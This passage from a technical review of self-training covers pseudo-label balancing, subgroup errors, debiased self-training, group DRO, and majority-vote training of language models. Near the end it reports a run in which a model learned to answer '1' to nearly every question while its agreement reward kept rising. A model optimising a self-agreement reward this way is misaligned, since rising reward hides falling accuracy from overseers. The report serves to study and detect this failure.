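A moderate error in the frequencies lowered performance by about 2 points. Assuming a strong imbalance that didn't exist lowered it by 37 points, to about 10 points below a model trained on the labelled data alone. The geometric mean fell to 19.5, compared with 51.0 without the unlabelled data, so the model must have done very badly on at least one class. Estimating the frequencies solved most of the problem, but the estimate depends on the model making the same kinds of mistakes on both sets of data, which may not be true of slides from a new hospital.

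Wang and colleagues avoid the need for class frequencies. Their method keeps a running average $\hat p$ of the model's predictions on unlabelled data and subtracts its logarithm from the class scores before choosing a pseudo-label:

$$\tilde f = f - \lambda \log \hat p.$$

Suppose the predicted probability has averaged 0.15 for "plane" and 0.05 for "ship". With the paper's setting of λ = 0.5, the correction divides the odds of "plane" against "ship" by the square root of 3. This changes a prediction of 60 percent plane and 40 percent ship to 46 percent plane and 54 percent ship. The method also changes the loss so that the student has to separate favoured classes from neglected ones by a wider margin.

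With four labels per class on CIFAR-10, the score correction raised FixMatch's accuracy from 86.1 to 93.3 percent, and adding the margins raised it to 94.6. With 25 labels per class, the whole method added only half a point. It added 11.4 points when the largest class had 200 times as many labels as the smallest but the unlabelled data was evenly split among the classes.

These tests used equal numbers of pictures from every class. If one class is more common in the population, the correction penalises it even when the model predicts it at the right rate. That may be desirable if all classes matter equally, but it can lower accuracy on that population.

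On the hurricane tweets, Zou and colleagues found that this correction could make training unstable and left the pseudo-labels very uneven. Their accuracies, in percent, also show how quickly extra labels reduce the differences between methods:

| Method | 3 labels per class | 10 labels per class | 50 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labels | 39.3 | 66.7 | 78.4 |
| Score correction | 44.4 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
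| FlexMatch | 44.8 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| FreeMatch thresholds | 46.1 | 71.4 | 79.4 |
| Equal draws from a memory bank | 58.1 | 73.4 | 78.9 |

### Pseudo-balancing for faces

Dong and colleagues balanced pseudo-labels in a case where the classes are also demographic groups. After each round, their pseudo-balancing method sorts the confident predictions into "male" and "female" and draws the same number from each. Equal numbers suit FairFace because it is close to balanced, at 53 percent male.

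With FixMatch and a threshold of 0.9, pseudo-balancing raised accuracy on women from 54.1 to 77.3 percent, a benefit ratio of 0.92. But accuracy on men fell from 97.4 to 82.4 percent, a much larger loss than true labels would have caused. With a threshold of 0.6, accuracy was 70.0 percent on women and 91.1 percent on men. Pseudo-balancing worked best with FlexMatch, where it reversed the overshoot and gave 77.1 percent on women and 89.6 percent on men.

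Pseudo-balancing can also do harm. When Dong and colleagues used only photographs of East Asian women, balancing lowered FixMatch's accuracy on women from 74.6 to 44.1 percent, below that of the original classifier. This is probably because every photograph was of a woman, so drawing half of the pseudo-labels from the "male" predictions made half of them wrong.

Even with a smaller version of FairFace that had equal numbers of men and women, FlexMatch with pseudo-balancing reached only 40.1 percent on women, although this may have been a single unlucky run.

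### When correcting the classes misses the subgroup

In the face study, correcting the classes directly changed the accuracy for the demographic groups. But most subgroups are spread across classes, so the class totals can be right even when a subgroup's labels are badly wrong. Suppose two hospitals supply slides to a model that detects tumours.

| Hospital | Slides with a tumour | Healthy slides | Mistakes | Error rate |
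|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 900 | 50 healthy slides labelled "tumour" | 2.8% |
| B | 100 | 100 | 50 tumours labelled "healthy" | 25% |

The model misses half of hospital B's tumours even though each class has 1,000 pseudo-labels, the correct number. DARP, equal sampling and class thresholds don't fix this because the class totals are already correct and balanced.

Applying the same methods separately within each hospital could help, because the imbalance is then visible in B's 50 "tumour" labels and 150 "healthy" ones. This requires a record of each slide's hospital and a good estimate of how common tumours are there. Assuming that B has the same tumour rate as A could create new errors if B treats sicker patients. If nobody has recorded the subgroups, such as breeds or accents, the remedy has to work without subgroup counts.

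### Separate parts for making and using pseudo-labels

Chen and colleagues developed debiased self-training, which changes the network so that its wrong pseudo-labels have less influence on later ones. It requires no class frequencies or subgroup records. An image classifier has a large shared part that extracts features from the image and a small final part, called a head, that turns those features into class probabilities. In FixMatch, the same head makes the pseudo-labels and learns from them.

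In debiased self-training, the main head makes the pseudo-labels but learns only from true labels. A second head, which the user discards after training, learns only from the pseudo-labels. Both heads use the same features, so the unlabelled data still improve those features, but a wrong "cat" label on a husky can't directly train the main head to classify huskies as cats.

A third head improves the features. Training makes this worst-case head agree with the labelled examples but disagree as much as possible with the current pseudo-labels:

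$$h_{\text{worst}} = \arg\max_{h'}\;\big[L_{\text{pseudo}}(h') - L_{\text{labelled}}(h')\big].$$

The shared part then learns features that make even this head's predictions match the pseudo-labels. This moves unlabelled pictures away from the boundaries between classes, where a small change in the head would change their labels. The two steps alternate throughout training.

The table shows accuracy on the weakest classes of CIFAR-100 with four labels per class and a pretrained network.

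| Method | Ten worst classes | Twenty worst classes |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| With separate heads | 21.0% | 28.5% |
| With the worst-case head as well | 19.7% | 34.5% |

The worst classes may differ from row to row, but if a model's twenty worst classes average 34.5 percent, any other twenty must average at least as much. The twenty classes that FixMatch almost never classified correctly therefore gained at least 33.5 points on average. This doesn't show that every class improved over its baseline accuracy.

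The worst-case head slightly lowered the average of the ten worst classes, though the difference is small enough to be chance. If most of a class's pseudo-labels are wrong, moving its pictures away from the boundary can push them further into the wrong class.

Separating the heads produced much of the average gain. Two heads that taught each other reached 53.4 percent accuracy across all classes, hardly better than FixMatch. When one head only made pseudo-labels and the other only trained on them, accuracy was 60.6 percent, and adding the worst-case head raised it to 70.4. In Chen and colleagues' tests on the same task, FlexMatch reached 63.4 percent and Wang and colleagues' correction reached 65.7. Combining debiased self-training with FlexMatch gave 71.2 percent.

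Debiased self-training helped less with more labels, improving FixMatch by 17.3 points with 400 labels and 7.8 with 1,000. The method increased training time from 104 to 111 hours on four graphics cards and adds no computation when the finished model makes predictions. It might also help subgroups hidden within classes, because it doesn't count classes, but these results cover only the classes.

### Minimising the loss of the worst group

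If someone has recorded each example's group, training can aim directly at the group that does worst. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, looks for the model *f* that solves

$$\min_f \max_g \;\mathrm{Loss}(f, P_g),$$

where *P*ᵍ is the data of group *g*. Ordinary training minimises the average loss instead. Group DRO needs enough labels in every group, because a model can memorise a handful of labelled examples and appear to have solved that group.

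*Semi-supervised Group DRO* (Awasthi, Kale and Pensia, 2024) illustrates the problem with three groups. Two large groups follow opposite rules, and a small third group follows one of those rules but has inputs that vary much more. A model trained only on the large groups averages their rules and predicts zero for everyone. If the third group's inputs have a standard deviation of 10, its squared error is then 100. The best compromise for all three groups has a worst-group error of 400/121, or about 3.3.

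Their method uses the well-labelled groups to make pseudo-labels for the others. In its simplest form:

1. Train a separate model for each group that has plenty of labels.
2. For each group with few or no labels, find the well-labelled group whose model works best on it.
3. Use that model to pseudo-label the poorly labelled group.
4. Train one final model to minimise the largest regret across all groups.

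Regret is a group's loss minus the lowest loss that any model of the same type could reach on that group. Using regret keeps a group with unreliable labels from dominating training merely because no model could predict those labels well. For a pseudo-labelled group, the method measures disagreement with the pseudo-labels.

In a simulation of the three-group example with 20 inputs, the method came close to the best possible result with a single label from the small group, because one label was enough to show which rule that group followed. Standard group DRO needed about as many labels as there were inputs.

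The method depends on similarity between groups. For each poorly labelled group *g*, there has to be a well-labelled group *g*′ whose best model *f*\*ᵍ′ works nearly as well as the group's own best model *f*\*ᵍ:

$$\mathrm{Loss}(f^*_{g'},P_g)-\mathrm{Loss}(f^*_g,P_g) \le \Delta.$$

The two groups' inputs can look quite different, as long as the same rule connects them to the labels. Awasthi and colleagues prove that the method's extra error depends on Δ and on how well a model can fit the hardest group, and that in the worst case every method's extra error depends on both. The evidence is mainly theoretical, with small proof-of-concept experiments.

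If no similar group exists, the pseudo-labels will be wrong and step 4 will train the model to fit them closely. The worst-group loss may then be low during training even though the group's true accuracy is poor. A few labels from each weak group are therefore essential for choosing its teacher and checking the result.

### Choosing a remedy, or keeping the baseline

The pseudo-label audit and the reruns narrow the choice of remedy. This table is only a starting point, because no experiment has compared all these remedies on the same subgroups.

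| Finding | What to try first | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| True labels on the accepted examples remove the loss | More labels from the subgroup, then debiased self-training | Knowing where to find members of the subgroup |
| A frozen teacher removes the loss | A frozen teacher or debiased self-training | Nothing extra |
| Few of the subgroup's examples pass the threshold, but their labels are right | More weight on those examples, or a lower threshold for the subgroup | Subgroup membership, and a labelled sample to check precision |
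| Some classes receive too many pseudo-labels and others too few | DARP if the class shares are known, otherwise Wang and colleagues' correction | True class shares for DARP |
| Class totals are right, but one group's labels are wrong | Labels from that group, or a teacher from a similar group | Group membership |
| The teacher is wrong about most of the subgroup | More labels, and no pseudo-labels from this subgroup until the teacher improves | Subgroup membership |

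Wrong labels were the main problem for subgroup B in the previous section's invented reruns, so more labels would be the first choice, and reweighting should wait until the labels are better.

A sensible procedure is as follows:

1. Decide in advance how much accuracy each subgroup may lose, if any.
2. Try the remedy that fits the main cause, changing one thing at a time.
3. Retrain with several seeds and measure every subgroup again, including those that were doing well. The Jigsaw and face results both show a remedy moving a loss from one subgroup to another.
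4. If a subgroup still loses more than the limit, try the next cause or collect more labels.
5. Use fresh test examples for the final decision, because repeated choices on the same test set will favour lucky results.

The baseline model is the safer choice if no remedy brings the subgroup losses within the limit, if an important subgroup has too few test examples to rule out a serious loss, or if self-training gains no more than extra training on the labelled examples would.

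A laboratory that knows where each slide came from could keep both models, using the baseline for slides from hospital B and the self-trained model for the rest. This can't work for a class such as "dog", because the class is what the model has to predict. For demographic groups, it would mean recording each person's group and treating people differently because of it, which raises legal and ethical questions that higher accuracy doesn't resolve.

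## When large models train on their own answers

Language models can also self-train, as can vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. A pseudo-label is then usually the final answer to a question, such as the result of a maths problem, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving it. Training usually goes like this:

1. Sample several solutions to each question. The model picks its words partly at random, so the solutions differ.
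2. Decide which solutions to trust. In majority voting, the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label, even if it has fewer than half of the votes. If the right answer is already known, keep the solutions that reach it.
3. Train the model to imitate the trusted solutions (fine-tuning), or reward them so that they become more likely (reinforcement learning).
4. Sample new solutions from the updated model and repeat.

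Agreement among samples replaces the confidence threshold. For example, a user might accept a pseudo-label only if six of eight solutions give the same answer. Subgroups can be difficulty levels, topics or languages. The experiments below compare difficulty levels, individual problems and subjects, but not languages.

### Voting on easy and hard questions

Suppose a model answers each question eight times, and each answer has a 70 percent chance of being right on an easy question and a 30 percent chance on a hard one. The result for the hard question depends on whether the wrong answers are all the same or spread over several alternatives. In the table, ties are broken at random.

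| Question | Most common answer is right | Coverage if six must agree | Precision if six must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, one wrong answer | 87% | 56% | 98% |
| Hard, one wrong answer | 13% | 56% | 2% |
| Hard, seven equally likely wrong answers | 52% | 1.1% | 99% |

When all the mistakes on the hard question agree, requiring six votes makes its pseudo-labels worse. Its coverage also matches the easy question's, so the votes can't be used to tell the two apart. When the mistakes are scattered, the accepted labels are nearly all correct, but the question almost disappears from the training data. Majority voting can therefore cause both wrong labels and selection shift.

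More samples don't solve the problem of a shared mistake. With 64 samples, the most common answer would be right 99.96 percent of the time on the easy question and 0.04 percent on the hard one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, express this as a formula for questions with two possible answers:

$$U = B + (1-2B)\,V.$$

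*U* is the chance that the vote is wrong. *B* is 1 if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. *V* is the chance that the vote differs from the model's most likely answer. In the example, *V* is about 0.13 for both questions, so *U* is about 0.13 for the easy one and 0.87 for the hard one with a single wrong answer. Taking more samples reduces *V* but does not change *B*, and in general nobody can determine *B* without outside information.

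Training then strengthens whichever answer won. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that if the winning answer has probability *p*, the ideal update changes it to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p},$$

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its previous version. With β = 1, a winner at 70 percent rises to 86 percent. If that winner is wrong and has one rival, the right answer falls from 30 to 14 percent. A real training step moves only part of the way, but repeated steps have the same effect.

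*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several test sets and finds that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. *TRUER* (2026) finds questions where the right answer was among 32 samples but lost the vote. In the final stretch of one training run on maths problems, 82 percent of the reward errors were rewards for wrong answers.

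### Filtering by known answers

Filtering against known answers removes every solution with a wrong final answer, though the remaining solutions may still contain faulty reasoning. Hard questions still supply fewer training examples, because the model solves them less often. With eight samples per question, a question the model answers correctly 70 percent of the time supplies 5.6 correct solutions on average, while one it answers correctly 5 percent of the time supplies 0.4, and about two times in three it supplies none.

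*Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (Guo, Xi and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 7,183 geometry problems with pictures. The researchers trained two vision-language models, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-4B. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote 8 or 16 solutions per problem, a filter kept those with the right answer, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them.

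Problems were sorted into five difficulty levels of roughly equal size, based on 64 answers per problem sampled from Qwen2-VL. The easiest level supplied 51.1 percent of the accepted solutions and the hardest only 1.5 percent. Over the rounds, the share of the data from problems that the model always solved grew, while the share from problems it solved one time in four shrank.

The solutions to hard problems also became shorter. They were the longest in the first round but the shortest by the fifth, when they had shrunk by 56.5 percent to an average of 136 tokens (words or pieces of words). Solutions to the easiest problems stayed about the same length. Counting accepted solutions by difficulty would miss this change.

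Guo and colleagues tried four ways to rebalance the data:

- **Clipping** keeps at most four correct solutions per problem.
- **Padding** repeats a problem's correct solutions until every solved problem appears equally often.
- **Extra sampling** draws more solutions for problems that the model often gets wrong.
- **Guided sampling** starts the model partway through a correct solution and lets it finish.

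The table shows accuracy after the fifth round, in percent, averaged over three test sets.

| Training | Qwen2-VL, 8 samples | Qwen2-VL, 16 samples | InternVL2.5, 8 samples | InternVL2.5, 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 31.2 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| Ordinary self-training | 41.0 | 41.4 | 48.3 | 49.6 |
| Clipping | 41.8 | 42.4 | 49.4 | 47.9 |
| Padding | 42.8 | 42.3 | 50.0 | 51.9 |
| Extra sampling | 42.5 | 42.0 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
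| Guided sampling | 42.3 | 43.9 | 50.8 | 50.0 |

Ordinary self-training produced most of the improvement, and rebalancing changed the result by −1.7 to +2.6 points. Only padding and guided sampling helped in all four settings. The paper's abstract reports a larger gain of 3.86 points, which matches the average lead of the best method in each setting on the one test set drawn from the same source as the training problems.

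With Qwen2-VL and 16 samples, padding cut the easiest level's share to 24.8 percent and raised the hardest level's to 6.6 percent. Padding gives every solved problem the same weight, so the two shares should have been about the same if the model had solved every problem in both levels. The gap suggests that the model found a correct solution for only about a quarter of the hardest problems, and padding can't help with the rest because it only repeats solutions the model has already found.

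Guo and colleagues report that ordinary self-training substantially improved performance on the hardest problems, and that padding improved it further. Selection shift may therefore have limited the gain on these problems without causing a loss. However, they give this result only as a chart, and the main results are averages over whole test sets.

### Two studies that used agreement

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced EasyRL in *Easy Samples Are All You Need*. The method trains first on easy problems with true labels, then on harder ones without labels. They used 20,000 maths problems rated for difficulty from 1 to 10. The 2,000 labelled problems were rated from 3 to 4.5, and the 18,000 unlabelled ones from 5 to 10.

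After training on the labelled problems, the model answered each unlabelled problem twice. If the two answers agreed, that answer became the pseudo-label. If they differed, the model could reconsider them, and problems that were still too uncertain were left for the next round. Each round of reinforcement learning used the labelled problems and the newly accepted ones.

Agreement between two answers is a weak check. In the earlier example, two answers to the hard question that has only one wrong answer would agree 58 percent of the time, and 84 percent of those agreements would be wrong. Still, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels rose over three rounds. The average difficulty of all the unlabelled problems was 6.93, and by the third round the accepted problems averaged 7.03 for a small model and 7.43 for a larger one. Some of this increase in difficulty follows from the design, since each round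 uses the problems left over from the previous one.

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on five maths tests and on science questions that were not part of its training. The baseline model learned only from the easy labelled problems.

| Model | Maths average | Biology | Chemistry | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.5 | 18.6 | 24.6 | 26.4 |
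| Baseline | 43.3 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 32.9 |
| EasyRL, round 1 | 45.3 | 28.6 | 23.1 | 27.9 |
| EasyRL, round 2 | 46.6 | 28.6 | 20.8 | 37.1 |
| EasyRL, round 3 | 50.6 | 31.4 | 24.6 | 35.7 |

In the first round, accuracy in physics fell by 5 points while the maths average rose. By the third round, all three sciences were above the baseline. The chemistry scores are consistent with a test of 130 questions, so the drop in round 2 amounts to three fewer correct answers.

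A model trained with true labels for all 20,000 problems averaged 49.5 percent on the maths tests, which gives EasyRL a benefit ratio of 1.18. But two of the five tests have only 30 and 40 problems, and six extra correct answers on those two account for 3.7 of the 4 points gained between rounds 2 and 3. Yu and colleagues also report gains on the hardest unlabelled problems, rated 9 to 10, but show accuracy by difficulty only as a chart.

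Self-training did harm in Kulkarni (2025), *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models*. The task was to identify product attributes, such as the pattern on a suitcase, from shop photographs. Kulkarni fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 627 attributes that a larger model had labelled, then used the fine-tuned model to pseudo-label 5,000 unlabelled listings. The model answered each question seven times, and the most common answer became the pseudo-label if it won more than half the votes.

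Fine-tuning on the solutions that matched the vote lowered accuracy from 75.1 to 66.5 percent. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raised accuracy to 85.7 percent. DPO pairs a solution that matches the vote with one that doesn't, and trains the model to make the first more likely relative to the second.

The amount of unlabelled data also mattered:

| Unlabelled listings | Fine-tuning on the winning answers | DPO |
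|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.5% | 81.6% |
| 2,000 | 75.5% | 83.6% |
| 3,000 | 73.0% | 84.0% |
| 4,000 | 73.1% | 85.2% |
| 5,000 | 66% | 85.7% |

With 1,000 listings, ordinary fine-tuning beat the baseline by 3.4 points, so a small trial would have looked promising. Kulkarni suggests that a small model writes very similar solutions and that training on them reinforces its early mistakes.

Both methods began with the same model and the same voting rule, so the first set of pseudo-labels can't explain the difference. One likely reason is that DPO needs a losing answer, so it skips any question on which all seven answers agree. Fine-tuning keeps those questions, which are mostly easy or ones where the model repeats the same mistake. The data cover twelve types of product, from saris to watches, but Kulkarni reports only overall accuracy, so accuracy may have fallen for some types even with DPO.

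The reinforcement learning in EasyRL also ignores questions on which all the sampled answers get the same reward, because it compares each solution's reward with the average for that question. If six of eight solutions match the pseudo-label, those six are 0.25 above the average and the other two are 0.75 below it. If all eight match, they all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from that question. EasyRL kept 2,000 true labels in every round and postponed uncertain problems. Any of these differences from Kulkarni's fine-tuning could explain why EasyRL did better, and neither study tested them one at a time on the other's task.

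### Results by test set and by problem

Several studies from 2026 examine test-time reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority vote on the questions it will be tested on. *CoRE* (2026) reports that this method raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 points across 42 combinations of model and test set.

Wang and colleagues report results for each test set separately. The table shows the percent accuracy of two sizes of the same model before and after majority-vote training.

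| Test set | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AMC (competition maths) | 22.0 → 33.6 | 43.1 → 52.7 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 50.7 → 62.3 | 74.0 → 79.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 24.1 → 23.5 | 34.3 → 36.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (maths questions only) | 39.5 → 10.9 | 72.4 → 76.1 |

Each test set had its own separately trained copy of the model, so the test sets aren't subgroups within one run. Still, baseline accuracy alone doesn't predict where self-training helps. The small model improved on AMC, where it started at 22.0 percent, but collapsed on MMLU-Pro, where it started at 39.5 percent. A modified form of DPO, which makes smaller updates when the vote is close, raised the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy to 45.3 percent.

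Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Majority-vote training raised Llama-3.2-3B's average accuracy on MATH-500 from 43.9 to 52.1 percent, but they classified 53.8 percent of the problems as degraded and 0.2 percent as learned.

These figures are inconsistent. According to Lin and colleagues, the degraded problems lost an average of 63 points, which would lower average accuracy by about 34 points. Only the learned problems, 0.2 percent of the total, gained. The scores for individual problems must therefore measure something other than test accuracy or contain an error, so it isn't safe to conclude that more than half of the problems got worse.

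In their record of the votes on problems that ended up degraded or were always wrong, the right answer won about 58 percent of the votes early in training and almost none by the final third. The share of problems whose winning answer changes from one step to the next fell before test accuracy did. Anyone can track this share without true labels and use a drop as a warning, although the share also falls when the model settles on right answers.

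Which answer wins can depend on chance. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, simulated a question with two close leading answers, and the one that started behind won 30 percent of the runs. They also trained real models on multiple-choice questions. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, one answer reached a probability of at least 95 percent on 1,792 questions, and no other answer later overtook it on any of them. Comparing subgroups that have few questions therefore requires several training runs.

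In the worst case, a model learns to give the same answer to every question. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to answer "1" to nearly every question. Its reward kept rising because its sampled answers agreed with each other, while its accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent, about the share of questions whose correct answer is 1.

He et al. found that the size of the training set affects this risk. With the same model, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, but with 512 or more, the reward rose while accuracy fell. They then chose 32 problems whose initial pseudo-labels, set by vote, were nearly all wrong. Training on those still improved accuracy on two other maths tests.

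The earlier advice to measure the baseline twice also applies when the subgroups are difficulty levels. One set of samples should be used to sort the questions and another to measure baseline accuracy. A model that answers a question correctly 50 percent of the time has about a 14 percent chance of getting two or fewer right answers in eight samples, which would make the question look hard.
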